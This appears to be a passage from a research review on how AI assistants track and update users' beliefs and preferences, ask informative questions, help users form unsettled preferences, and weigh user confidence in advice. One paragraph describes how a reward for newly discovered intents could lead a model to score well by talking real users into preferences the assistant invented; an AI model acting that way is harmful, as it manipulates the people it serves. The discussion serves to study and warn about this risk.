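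In *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026), an ordinary program applies Bayes' rule instead of the language model, which sees only the resulting probabilities. The paper compares this external tracker with one that the model writes in prose, using a puzzle in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. Before opening a door, the model can listen for the tiger at a small penalty, and it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. With the external tracker, GPT-4o listened 1.45 times per game on average and chose the right door in 38 of 40 games. With the prose tracker, it never listened and chose the right door in 32 games, the same number as with no tracker.

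That advantage may be smaller than it looks, because a separate run of the external tracker with the same settings succeeded in only 21 of 25 games. On a larger task with 64 possible states, the external tracker showed no clear gain, and the prose tracker had the highest average score. The program also requires, in advance, the probability of each observation in each state. The puzzle's rules supply the 85%, but an assistant has no such rules for how often a particular person says "I think" when unsure.

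### Whether models notice that a preference has changed

Even a careful record becomes wrong when the user changes. *HorizonBench*, by Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), tests whether models detect such changes. It contains 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversations. In one example, a restaurant owner going through a break-up likes to be comforted with stories. After several events, including a fire at the restaurant, she prefers step-by-step plans. When she asks for a "confidence jolt" before a radio debate, the model has to choose among five replies, one of which tells her a story, as she used to prefer.

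The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8% of the time, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Scores below chance are possible because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without the history. When a preference had changed, models chose the outdated reply in 29.2% of their wrong answers on average, compared with 25% if errors were spread evenly. Accuracy was only 2.7 points lower on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. Most of the difficulty therefore lies in working out what users want at all, and relying on old preferences adds somewhat to it.

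Li and colleagues ran a matched-evidence test to check whether the newer GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon were simply losing the relevant messages in a long history. For 200 questions about changed preferences, they kept only the conversations that showed the old preference, the life event and any later sign of the new preference. In another version, they added one sentence in which the user states the change.

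| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations and a stated change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| The model's own notes on those conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

Removing the irrelevant messages did not help, so the models had trouble drawing the conclusion even from the relevant messages alone. Telling them the conclusion helped a great deal, though GPT-6 Astra still missed about half. Taking notes made the results worse, even though the models were told to record any preference that had changed and why. Mem0 did not meaningfully improve the results either. GPT-4.1 scored 19.9% with it and 19.3% when reading the full history.

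People can often draw these conclusions. Given the old preference and the user's messages about the life event, at least two of three annotators picked the intended new preference for 52 of 60 questions. Their task was easier than the models' because they chose between short descriptions instead of full replies. The benchmark also never lets a model ask the user questions, though a sensible assistant might do so after hearing about a fire.

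To make the simulated changes realistic, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants named an event they were planning, rated six preferences it might affect, and rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of that movement may be noise, since people don't rate themselves identically twice. Most events left preferences roughly unchanged, so an assistant that discarded its record whenever it learned of an event would usually lose accurate information.

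### When to lower, re-ask or delete an entry

Designers have long let old evidence fade. *The Lumiere Project* (2013) describes a user model for Microsoft Excel, from the 1990s, in which experts set how quickly some of a user's actions stopped being relevant to their current goal. *Springdrift* (2026), a system for running AI agents, halves its confidence in a stored fact every 30 days by default:

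confidence now = original confidence × 2^(−age in days / 30)

It does this calculation when it reads the fact, so the original figure stays on file.

This formula suits confidence in a record, but it would give wrong results in the worked example. The 0.81 probability that the user is unsure would fall to 0.41 after 30 days and 0.20 after 60. The assistant assumes 0.30 for someone it knows nothing about, so it would end up treating the user as surer than a stranger only because time had passed. *PersonaTree* (2026) avoids this by moving the log-odds back towards a baseline. With a baseline of 0.30, the probability is 0.58 halfway back and settles at 0.30 if there is no new evidence. The assistant should keep the user's own credence at 0.6, but trust it less or widen the distribution around it. Time alone gives no reason to think the user now finds March less likely.

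How quickly a stored entry decays should depend on the entry. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* has a model set a separate decay rate for each statement. In interviews about AI companions for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), one person complained that a companion still remembered a cold from weeks earlier. Another preferred that a companion not remember a passing mood at all, but said that "if it has to be remembered, one week is enough."

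Some events, such as the user reading the consulate's page, should change an entry immediately, even if the entry is recent. Kwon found that mem0 and LangMem updated their records well when the correction came up in the same session. When the correction happened outside the session, both kept the old fact without marking it as stale, and an agent using that fact approved about 70% of requests it should have refused.

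If the assistant suspects that an entry is out of date, it should check before relying on it. *Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (2026) separates matters on which the user is the authority, such as what they want, from those that an outside source settles, such as schedules. The assistant can look up the month, but only the user can say whether they still have doubts about moving. A neutral question, such as "where have you got to with the move?", is better than "are you still unsure about moving?", which suggests the answer.

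Designers disagree about whether to delete a user's outdated preferences. *EvoMemState* (2026) tells its model to keep an old preference unchanged when a new one replaces it, and to link the two. The history can be useful, for example to show that the user has changed their mind three times about moving. But old entries do harm if the assistant keeps acting on them. In a test in *TEPA* (2026) where users' preferences reversed, an agent that only added to its memory succeeded 13.8% of the time, compared with 83.7% for one with no memory. Labelling old entries as outdated may not be enough to prevent this, because *STALE* (2026) reports that models can recognise a memory as outdated and still fail to act on the newer one.

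A reasonable compromise is to keep superseded entries but hide them from the model that writes the replies. Once the user has read the notice, the old 0.6 for March should be stored this way. If the user asks the assistant to forget that they ever doubted the move, it should delete the entry and anything inferred from it.

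## Asking about preferences the user has not settled

The standard way to find out whether the visa user wants to move is to treat the preference as a hidden fact about them and ask the question that should reveal the most about it. This works when users know what they want, but if they don't, the assistant may have to show or explain something before any question is useful, and what it shows can affect what they end up wanting.

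### How much a question is worth

The method starts with a list of things the user might want and a probability for each. Entropy, written H, measures how uncertain the assistant is overall. It is zero when one option is certain, one bit when two options are equally likely and two bits when four are. The expected information gain (EIG) of a question is the average reduction in entropy that its answer should bring:

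EIG = H(want) − average H(want | answer)

Suppose the visa user would move only to Lisbon, Porto, Toronto or Montreal, and the assistant considers all four equally likely. It asks, "Do you want to live in Europe?" What it learns from a "yes" depends on how well the user knows what they want.

| The user's answer | Lisbon and Porto, each | Toronto and Montreal, each | Entropy left | Information gained |
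|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 50% | 0% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Right 80% of the time | 40% | 10% | 1.72 bits | 0.28 bits |
| A guess | 25% | 25% | 2 bits | None |

A user who is right 80% of the time gives the assistant little more than a quarter of what a reliable user would. An easier question may then be better, even if it divides the options less evenly. If the same user knows for certain whether Toronto is their choice, "Is it Toronto?" is worth 0.81 bits, nearly three times as much as the question about Europe. ("Right" here means that the answer matches the city the user would really choose, which takes for granted that there is one.)

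The formula has an equivalent form that shows where the user's doubt comes in:

EIG = H(answer) − average H(answer | want)

The first term is how unpredictable the answer is to the assistant. The second is how unpredictable it would still be if the assistant knew what the user wanted, and it grows when users are unsure. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that asks about ice cream to learn someone's taste in films. The system can't predict the answer, so the first term is large, but the second is equally large, so the question is worthless. The paper points out that earlier systems built on language models generally left out the second term, which amounts to assuming that users always know their answers.

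### Language models that choose their questions

In 1956, the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed choosing experiments by expected information gain. For decades the method suited only problems with a short, fixed list of features, because someone had to specify everything a person might care about. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to list the features.

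Their system, OPEN, learns which news articles a person would like to read. GPT-4 first names ten relevant features, such as whether an article discusses science, and a separate statistical program keeps a distribution over how much the user values each one. The program finds the most informative comparison between two pairs of features, and GPT-4 turns it into an ordinary question with an example of each option. After each answer, the program updates the distribution using a standard model of choice, which converts the difference in value between two options into the probability that the user picks one of them. The formula is the same one that ITSPOKE's detector applied to its score. Under this model, the user usually picks the option they value more, and chooses at random if they value both equally. This allows for unreliable answers, but the model can't distinguish a user who likes both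 options equally from one who has no idea, since both would choose at random.

About 40 people tried each version of the system. They answered questions for five minutes and then chose between 15 pairs of New York Times articles. OPEN predicted their choices better than systems in which GPT-4 chose the questions or made the predictions. People did significantly worse when they had to interpret the program's feature lists without GPT-4's wording. Handa and colleagues also asked people to rank the ten features by importance, but these rankings predicted their choices poorly. People who know which article they want may still be unable to explain why, so an assistant shouldn't rely only on what they say matters to them.

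BED-LLM doesn't need a list of features. A language model suggests what the user might want, and the system discards suggestions that conflict with what the user has already said. The model then proposes several questions and estimates how a user with each remaining preference would reply. The system uses these estimates to calculate each question's EIG. In the guessing game 20 Questions, this raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over simply telling the model to ask good questions. GPT-4o, for example, identified 93 of 100 animals instead of 45.

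In 20 Questions, the player being questioned knows the answer. Choudhury and colleagues also tested film preferences, with 200 simulated users who each answered five multiple-choice questions and then rated ten recommendations. Users rated BED-LLM's recommendations higher than those of a model that simply asked its own questions. A version without the formula's second term, which allows for unpredictable answers, did no better than that model, although it had done well in 20 Questions. Allowing for unpredictable answers seems to matter more when asking about tastes than about facts.

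Calculating all this before every question is slow. In *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) trained models to ask informative questions without doing the calculation each time, by rewarding them for high EIG and correct guesses in 20 Questions. The trained models ran 25 to 36 times faster than BED-LLM. The 7-billion-parameter model more than doubled its success rate, but the 14-billion-parameter model improved by only 4.2 points on animals and 1.8 on plants.

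The results also cast some doubt on BED-LLM's dependability. In Choudhury and colleagues' tests, it never lowered a model's success rate, but when Hartmann and colleagues rebuilt it for the larger model, it did worse on animals than the untrained model alone. Hartmann and colleagues' own method raised the smaller model's accuracy on a medical question-asking test from 46.7% to 47.6% and left the larger model's almost unchanged. They did not test the method on preferences.

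*Preference Construction* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) chooses each question by simulating the questions and answers that might follow it, since the best first question may be one that makes the second more useful. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to ask about general preferences, such as favourite film genre, before specific ones, such as directors.

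### When no question is needed

A question about preferences, like one about confidence, is worth asking only if the answer could change the reply. If all four cities require a police certificate that takes six weeks to arrive, the assistant can tell the user to order it first. Asking about Europe could provide up to one bit of information, but it wouldn't change that advice.

*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a rule. For each thing the user might want, the assistant lists the acceptable actions. If at least one action is on every list, the assistant takes it. If every list has something on it but no action is on all of them, the assistant asks the question that would decide between the lists. If nothing satisfies the user's requirements, no question about preferences will help, and the assistant should propose the smallest change to the requirements.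 For example, if no landlord offers a central flat at the rent a user insists on, the assistant should say so rather than ask about balconies.

Li and colleagues tested the rule on 4,320 problems about sharing out objects, scheduling meetings, choosing flats and matching pairs. GPT-6 Astra made the right decision on 92.6% of them. Of its 321 errors, 303 came on problems where it could already have acted, as did 468 of Claude Sonnet 5's 551. Sadi and colleagues found the opposite with factual questions, where models usually answered without asking for a missing detail. The difference may come from the instructions, since Li and colleagues listed asking as a permitted response, while Sadi and colleagues told models to answer concisely.

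GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on a subset of the problems rose from 92.6% to 97.6% when the researchers gave it more detailed instructions, which specified the answer's format and told it to write out its evidence, such as which actions each possible preference would allow. An assistant could do the same by drafting a reply for each preference the user might have and asking only if the drafts differ.

The rule doesn't account for probabilities, though. If an assistant is 99% sure that the user means Lisbon and a mistake would do no harm, it should go ahead, but under the rule it would ask. The rule also requires a complete list of what the user might want, which is impossible to write when the user hasn't yet thought of what will matter most to them.

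### Preferences that do not exist yet

Someone buying their first hiking boots can state a size, a budget and perhaps a colour, but may never have heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread, which affects where they can walk safely. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) use this example to argue that most research on asking users about their preferences assumes an expert user, who could state every preference if asked. They draw on work from the 1990s by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, the consumer researcher James Bettman and others, who argued that people often construct their preferences as they choose, rather than retrieve them from memory.

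If that is right, the standard method fails in two ways. An answer from someone who has no preference is a guess, so it provides zero bits of information however well the assistant words the question. And if the assistant helps the person form a preference, it changes what it was trying to measure. The EIG formula treats what the person wants as fixed before the conversation begins, with each answer bringing the assistant closer to it.

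Methods that mention the problem of unsettled preferences don't necessarily solve it. Despite their paper's title, Wang and colleagues assume that each person has a fixed scoring of the options and sometimes misreports it. Montazeralghaem and colleagues built a simulated user that can reply "I don't know", but only because its written profile has no entry on the subject, and nothing the assistant says or shows can add one.

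Users can also describe a preference before they have fully formed it. The visa user might ask for a "lively" neighbourhood without having considered whether that means bars, street markets or children playing outside. Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026), in *Let Me Clarify*, call such descriptions soft, and define softness as the variety of reasonable interpretations a description allows. People in their study largely agreed on which descriptions were softer, and the softer ones received more interpretations. The researchers note that users may discover what they mean only when they see the word applied to real items. An assistant could therefore show the user one street with bars and one with a market, and ask which is closer to "lively".

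### Questions, examples and explanations

Saracay and colleagues built COPREF, a model of users who have not settled their preferences. It borrows three categories from information economics, which classifies product features by what a buyer needs in order to judge them.

| Kind of feature | What the user lacks | What the assistant should offer | Example for the visa user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Nothing; they know what they want | A question | The highest rent they can pay |
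| Experience | A sense of the options | Examples | How busy a street they would enjoy |
| Credence | Background knowledge | An explanation | Whether to stay in their current pension scheme |

Each simulated user starts with a few preferences and forms more when the assistant uses the right approach for each feature. Asking a question works only for search features. Giving an example also works for experience features, and giving an explanation also works for credence features. In this model, asking a first-time mover which pension scheme they prefer achieves nothing until the assistant has explained what would happen to their contributions.

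To test these ideas, the researchers had 25 people imagine shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, such as price, neckline and material, participants could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Everyone needed help with at least one feature, and 44% asked for both examples and explanations. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. For every feature except gender, different people chose different options, so a designer can't decide in advance which features need explaining.

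The study shows that people often can't answer at first but usually can after the help they chose. It's unclear whether the help led to considered preferences, because any typed text counted as an answer, and some participants may have written something just to move on. There was also no comparison group that got the same question twice without help.

COSHOP, the researchers' benchmark, tests whether assistants can work with users who have not settled their preferences. An assistant talks to a simulated shopper for up to five turns, searches a catalogue of clothes, films or books, and recommends five items. The shopper then picks one, using only the preferences they have formed so far. The assistant succeeds if the pick is the target, an item that a real customer bought or rated highly.

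Claude Sonnet 4.6 was accurate 94.3% of the time when it received all the shopper's preferences at the start, but only 27.6% of the time when it had to find them out through conversation. Some of that drop comes from having to ask, not from the shopper's preferences being unsettled. GPT-5.2's results separate these two causes better. It scored 57.0% when a question was enough to learn each preference and 27.7% when some preferences needed examples or explanations.

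None of the five models offered explanations unprompted, even though their instructions summarised the theory behind the three categories. The models showed examples, but tended to describe them by features the shopper had already mentioned. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions with complete ones, its accuracy rose from 36% to 46%. In a fifth of its questions, GPT-5.2 only asked shoppers to confirm something they had already made clear, such as whether a "strong preference" was a requirement.

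However, the simulated shoppers may know less about their own tastes than real shoppers do. Saracay and colleagues used customers' purchase records to assign features to categories. If a customer chose a feature much more often than its share of the catalogue would predict, the feature counted as search. Features chosen about as often as predicted counted as experience, and those that were rare or chosen less often counted as credence. As a result, none of the 100 simulated fashion shoppers could answer a plain question about whether they wanted something waterproof, and none of the 100 simulated readers could name a preferred author without an explanation first, though most people could do both. The program that interpreted the assistants' questions identified the right feature only 74% of the time, so some good questions probably got no credit.

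### Learning what you want from drafts

Writers often find out what they want by reading a draft they dislike. *DISCOVERLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks for a personal essay in "a unique tone" but can't say what that means. The user finds one draft too emotional and the next too distant before they realise that they want something revealing but restrained.

Their simulated users have a hierarchy of intents, from broad to specific. A user who wants a poem with an animal in it might discover that the animal should be a pet, and only then that it should be a cat. Users can't state an intent until they have discovered it. An open question such as "what kind of pet?" therefore gets a vague reply, but a question that names a cat, or a draft about one, lets the user recognise the idea. Near misses can also help, because after enough drafts about dogs and rabbits, the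 user may work out that neither is right and move towards the cat.

The researchers used these simulated users to train two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Each reply earned a reward:

reward = number of newly discovered intents − length penalty

The penalty is between 0 and 1, so a long reply that uncovers one more intent is never worse than a short one that doesn't. This encourages the model to offer several different options while the user is vague and to refine one of them once the user is specific.

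On stories and poems, the fully trained Qwen model uncovered 45.2% of the scored intents, compared with 39.0% for Qwen with only an instruction to help users discover what they want. The score leaves out intents that every model uncovered and intents that no model uncovered. Training did not improve Llama's score on technical articles. The instruction alone often made Llama worse, because Llama then mostly asked questions that the simulated users couldn't answer.

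In a test, 75 people each wrote a story, poem or essay with one of three models. With the trained model, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original model and 72% for the original model with the instruction. If the groups were the same size, the gap between 84% and 80% is one person. Some participants praised the trained model for anticipating their ideas, while others found its options overwhelming or too similar. The study is therefore weak evidence that the training makes people happier with the help they get.

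The same conversations offer some support for the simulation's assumption that people don't abandon an intent once they have discovered it. Kim and colleagues found a real reversal in only four of the 75 conversations. But these were writing tasks that took about 15 minutes, and someone deciding whether to emigrate has far more time and reason to change their mind.

### Preferences that appear or fail midway

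Preferences can also change because of what the assistant finds. *ACCORD* (2026) tests assistants on shopping and travel booking with four kinds of preference. Some are firm, but the user forgot to mention them. Others are flexible, and the user would accept something else. Some are unachievable, like a colour that is out of stock, and the assistant has to negotiate an alternative. Triggered preferences form only when the assistant mentions something new. For example, a runner may have no view on carbon-fibre plates until the assistant describes a shoe that has them.

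Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of five models, met all of a user's preferences in 25.7% of shopping tasks and 21.0% of travel tasks. Its average scores, where 1 means fully satisfied, show which kinds of preference it met least well.

| Kind of preference | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Firm but unmentioned | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Flexible | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Unachievable | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Triggered | 0.23 | 0.65 |

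The low shopping score for triggered preferences may exaggerate the problem. In one sample task, the simulated user wants protein powder in a pack of 19 servings but is allowed to say so only if the assistant mentions that size. This example is less convincing than the carbon-fibre plates, because few real shoppers would suddenly develop such a preference, and those who had one could state it if asked.

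*ACCORD* also tried a prompt that made models declare, before every step, whether they were uncertain about the user's preferences. It made no consistent difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which met every preference in 29.1% of shopping tasks and 19.0% of travel tasks when given the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B asked so many questions that it completed only 22.5% of its travel tasks, down from 95.7%. The evidence prompt in *Ask, Relax, or Act?* was more successful, perhaps because it made models work out what difference their uncertainty made, not only whether they were uncertain. But the problems in that paper were much tidier, and neither prompt would reveal a preference the user has not yet formed.

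### What simulated users leave unproved

Most of this evidence comes from users simulated by language models. They make large experiments affordable and let researchers count undiscovered preferences, which nobody can do with real people. But their preferences follow rules that the researchers wrote, so a high score shows only that an assistant would do well with people who follow the same rules.

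The simulations also leave out the hardest case, in which the user has no preference to discover. Every COPREF shopper has a target item from the start, and every user in Kim and colleagues' simulation has a complete hierarchy of intents. The researchers know these preferences before the simulated users do. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation covers discovering preferences but not constructing them, because the assistant can bring out only preferences the user was already disposed to have. A real person who is undecided about moving may have no hidden answer, and could come to want either outcome depending on how the conversation goes.

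Simulated users are also unusually cooperative. In both systems, they never forget or reverse a preference. A COPREF shopper always settles a preference after one suitable example or explanation, while a real person might read an explanation several times and still be unsure. *ACCORD* warns that real users are noisier, and that better scores on its tasks may not mean more satisfied users.

The studies with real people are smaller and measure what happens during or just after the conversation. They show that people can state preferences after seeing examples, that a well-chosen series of comparisons can predict which articles people will pick, and that people are about equally satisfied with several writing assistants. They don't measure whether people still want the same thing a month later, which is what matters for a decision like emigrating.

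### How sure people are of what something is worth

Economists have long dealt with unsettled preferences when valuing things that have no market price, such as a protected landscape. They ask people what they would pay, and people tend to promise more than they later give. In *Using Donation Mechanisms to Value Nonuse Benefits from Public Goods*, Patricia Champ and colleagues (1997) asked people whether they would donate towards removing roads near the Grand Canyon, and then how sure they were on a scale from 1 to 10. When the researchers counted only those who answered 10, the promised donations came close to what a separate group actually gave.

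Later studies chose lower cut-offs, so the right one seems to depend on the survey. Finding it requires comparing survey answers with some real payments. An assistant could use the same kind of question without a precise cut-off. If the visa user says they would pay up to €900 a month for a flat but is only 4 out of 10 sure, the assistant shouldn't hide all the flats that cost €950.

*Cognitive Uncertainty* (Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber, 2023) measures people's doubt about whether they have made the best decision for themselves. In one experiment, people stated how much a lottery ticket was worth to them and then how certain they were, from 0% to 100%, that its true value to them lay within a narrow range around that amount. Their cognitive uncertainty is 100% minus their stated certainty. The certainty question has the same form as the one about ten cents in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*.

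People with more cognitive uncertainty reacted less to the facts of the problem. Their valuations changed less when the chance of winning changed, which made unlikely prizes look too valuable and likely ones not valuable enough. Enke and Graeber explain this as a pull towards a middling default answer. In simplified form:

stated value = λ × considered value + (1 − λ) × default

Here λ is 1 for someone who is completely sure and falls towards 0 as doubt grows. Suppose an assistant asks two people how much they want to move, from 0 to 100, and the default is 50. One is sure and says 70. The other would say 90 after careful thought, but their λ is currently 0.5, so they answer halfway between 50 and 90, which is also 70. A moderate answer can therefore reflect a mild preference or a stronger one that the person hasn't settled, and the assistant can't tell which unless it asks how sure they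 are.

Enke and Graeber studied lotteries, beliefs about probabilities and economic forecasts, which are much simpler than a decision to emigrate. The formula also assumes that a considered value exists. Still, a follow-up question about certainty takes a few seconds and can stop an assistant from treating a first guess as a settled requirement.

### When help becomes choosing

An assistant starts to influence an undecided user as soon as it chooses what to show them. If the first three flats it shows are all by the sea, the user may begin to care about the sea and never think about the commute. Holter and colleagues warn that too much guidance can steer people towards particular criteria. Even questions can steer people. One participant in Handa and colleagues' study complained that a chatbot ignored much of what they wrote, "as though it had its own 'agenda'."

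An assistant can't help people form preferences without influencing them, but that influence should come from facts that bear on the decision. A user who decides to stay in their job after learning that their pension contributions won't transfer is responding to such a fact. If they decide to stay because the assistant described staying first, the assistant has in effect chosen for them, even if everything it said was true.

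A designer can test across many users whether the way an assistant presents a choice affects what they decide. For example, 100 undecided people could read the case for moving abroad before the case for staying, and another 100 could read the same content in the opposite order. If 60 in the first group and 40 in the second decide to move, the order determined the choice of about one person in five. The designer could run the same test on which examples the assistant picks or which features it explains. The test can't identify the individuals who were swayed, but it would show whether one version of the assistant leads more people to decide to emigrate than another does.

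Training can make the problem worse. Kim and colleagues' reward gives a model a point for every new intent a user discovers. This is safe with simulated users, who can adopt only intents already in their hierarchy. Real people can also adopt ideas the assistant made up, so a model that earned the same reward from them could score well by talking them into new preferences. A better reward would also depend on whether people still endorsed those preferences later, which is slower and more expensive to measure. Doctors face a similar difficulty when they help patients choose a treatment. A company that wanted to sell something could also steer undecided users on purpose.

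Before showing the visa user any examples, the assistant can ask what they already care about, so that the examples don't replace their own criteria. It can include staying put among the options and describe an ordinary week in each place, with its drawbacks and attractions. If the user then says they want to move, the assistant should record in the entry's source field what they had just seen, and ask again on another day before the user gives notice on their flat. If they still don't know, the assistant should record "undecided". They may learn more from a month's trial in Lisbon than from another question.

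## Using the user's confidence to decide how to advise

An assistant can use an estimate of the user's confidence as evidence about the right answer, since people who are fairly sure of something often have a reason. The estimate also helps the assistant predict whether the user will follow advice that contradicts them.

### Combining two judgements

Suppose the visa user is 70% sure that the rule changed in March, and the assistant, from what it has found so far, is 80% sure that it didn't. Someone who knew both figures could turn each into odds and multiply them:

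odds of March = user's odds × assistant's odds = (0.7 / 0.3) × (0.2 / 0.8) = 0.58

Odds of 0.58 correspond to a probability of 0.58 / 1.58, or 37%. The user's opinion raises the assistant's probability for March from 20% to 37%, so March is still the less likely answer.

This calculation assumes even prior odds, meaning that "March" and "not March" were equally likely before either of them looked. If they weren't, both judgements already include the prior odds, so the assistant has to divide the product by those odds once. With a starting chance of 25%, the result is 64%, because the assistant's evidence only lowered the chance from 25% to 20%, while the user's raised it from 25% to 70%.

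The calculation also assumes that the user's 70% is accurate. If this user's "70%" answers are right only 55% of the time, the assistant should use 55%, which gives a result of 23%, and the user's opinion hardly matters. Without a record of the user's checked answers, the assistant can't assume that stated confidence is a good guide to accuracy. In a small pilot for *Who Should I Trust* (2023), which tested ways of adapting advice to the user's ability, people's confidence in their guesses about strangers' incomes had no statistical relation to their accuracy.

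Finally, the user's and the assistant's errors have to be independent. Suppose both have read the same forum post, and each is 80% sure of March because of it. Multiplying the odds gives 16 to 1, or 94%, but the right figure is still 80% because there is only one post. The same double counting happens if the user is repeating something the assistant said last week. *As Confidence Aligns* also found that users' confidence can move towards the assistant's after they have seen it. The assistant should therefore ask where the user's belief came from before counting it as a second opinion.

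Another way to combine two judgements is to choose between them case by case. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI check 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's model. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of several people was right 80.6% of the time. Using the people's vote only where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower raised accuracy to 89.3%. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the people 71.3%. The method worked because the AI's confidence was fairly well calibrated and the sentences it found hard were less hard for the people. An assistant with one user would probably gain less, because individuals were right only 75.1% of the time on average.

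An assistant could also learn from past decisions how to weigh the two judgements. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that, for yes-or-no outcomes, this learning can be more efficient if the AI's confidence is perfectly aligned with the person's.

### Five ways to respond

The combined figure tells the assistant what is probably true, but not how to say it. It has at least five options.

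| Response | When it fits | Example for the visa user |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | The evidence is clear and the user wants the fact | "It changed in May." |
| Show the evidence first | The user is unsure and can judge the evidence | "Here is the sentence from the notice." |
| Wait until the user commits | The user may know something the assistant doesn't | "Which month would you say, before I tell you what I found?" |
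| Ask for the reason behind a confident error | The user is sure and the evidence disagrees | "The notice says May. Where did you see March?" |
| Help the user calibrate | The user answers many similar questions that someone can check | "You were sure of ten dates, and six were right." |

For most factual questions, a direct answer is best. If the notice is clear, making a doubtful user read it first or guess the month wastes their time. The other responses are more useful when the assistant could be wrong or the user has to make the decision.

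Asking for a reason is useful even when the user is wrong, because the reason shows what kind of error the user made. A user who read an old forum post needs to see the notice, while one who has a letter from the consulate may be right about a different visa category. The assistant should give its evidence when it asks, so the user doesn't have to defend a mistake before learning it is one.

Showing people evidence instead of a verdict has had encouraging but mixed results. Jain and colleagues compared ten kinds of help on the sentences where their AI was unsure. Search results and quotations helped people when the AI was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong. Adding the AI's verdict and confidence led people to rely too much on the AI. With the evidence alone, the combined accuracy of people and AI rose to 91.3%. As people became more practised, however, the evidence stopped helping,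 and some of the help that included the AI's judgement made them do worse.

An assistant can also offer two possible answers instead of one. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw an AI's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI's first choice was right and by a non-significant 5.3 points where it was wrong. The paper describes this as over-reliance, although people did no worse on the questions the AI got wrong.

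Whether an explanation helps seems to depend on the task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* tested 80 students on logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, with an AI that was right 60% of the time. Students who saw only its answers scored 48.5% and corrected 27.5% of its mistakes, while those who also saw its explanations scored 72.5% and corrected 47.5%. But in another experiment, with visual puzzles, explanations made 27 students more confident without making them more accurate.

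### How confidence affects advice-taking

The 206 disagreements described earlier came from the same 27 students. The surer they were of their own answer, the less often they switched to the AI's. Each extra point of confidence on the five-point scale multiplied the odds of switching by 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.75), after controlling for whether the person and the AI were right.

We can't conclude much more than that from this sample. Each half of the experiment stopped after a student's fourth disagreement, so each student contributed only about eight. All were master's students in technical subjects, and the researchers chose this analysis after collecting the data. The result also doesn't show that confident students relied on the AI more sensibly, since rejecting advice is a mistake when the advice is right. Before seeing the AI's answer, the students were right only 37%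 of the time, yet their average confidence was 3.66 out of 5.

A larger experiment found a similar pattern and shows more clearly why it is a problem. In *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025), Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues asked 121 people to predict from short company summaries whether a share price would rise or fall. Participants then saw an AI's prediction and could change their own. When the two predictions differed, participants with above-median confidence switched to the AI's prediction 23.2% of the time, while the rest switched 42.3% of the time. The table shows results separately for correct and incorrect AI predictions.

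| Participant's confidence | Adopted the AI's prediction when it was right | Adopted it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High | 27.9% | 20.9% |
| Low | 41.2% | 43.2% |

Unsure people followed wrong advice about as often as right advice. The researchers told people, at random, that the AI was either 51% or 80% accurate, which made a significant difference to confident people but not to unsure ones. An assistant therefore can't assume that unsure users will examine its answer more carefully than confident users will.

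Takayanagi and colleagues suggest that adjusting people's confidence could improve their performance with the AI by nearly 50%. They got that figure by comparing cells of this table, not by changing anyone's confidence. People with low confidence adopted right advice 48% more often than people with high confidence, but they also adopted wrong advice more than twice as often. To get the benefit without the harm, a system would have to determine in advance whether the AI was right, in which case it could correct the AI instead.

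In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), more confident participants accepted fewer of an AI's suggestions when it gave no explanations. The correlation was −0.67, but it was based on only 16 participants.

Confidence also affects whether people ask for advice. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* reports two experiments from 2024 in which people planned events such as a camping trip or a staff retreat. In the first, 200 people could press a button to see a plan from GPT-4, and did so for 81% of events. They asked more often when they had less confidence in their own planning and more in the AI's. Of the plans they wrote after asking, 53% were more than 80% similar to the AI's text.

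The researchers had secretly removed an important step from the AI's plans. People who asked for a plan included the missing step 15% of the time, compared with 30% for those who didn't ask. In the second experiment, the researchers randomly gave 300 people either advice or none, and the AI's plans lacked three steps. Those with advice included 18% of the missing steps, compared with 25% for those without. Advice made plans more complete overall, but people who got it were less likely to notice what was missing. An assistant that knows its user is unsure could point out what its plan might have left out.

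The two experiments gave different results on how advice changes people's self-confidence. When people could choose whether to get advice, those who declined it gained more self-confidence from doing the task. When advice was randomly assigned, the opposite result mentioned earlier depended on how confident people had been beforehand, and the groups did not differ on average. Advice on two events also had no effect on how confident people felt before planning a later one alone.

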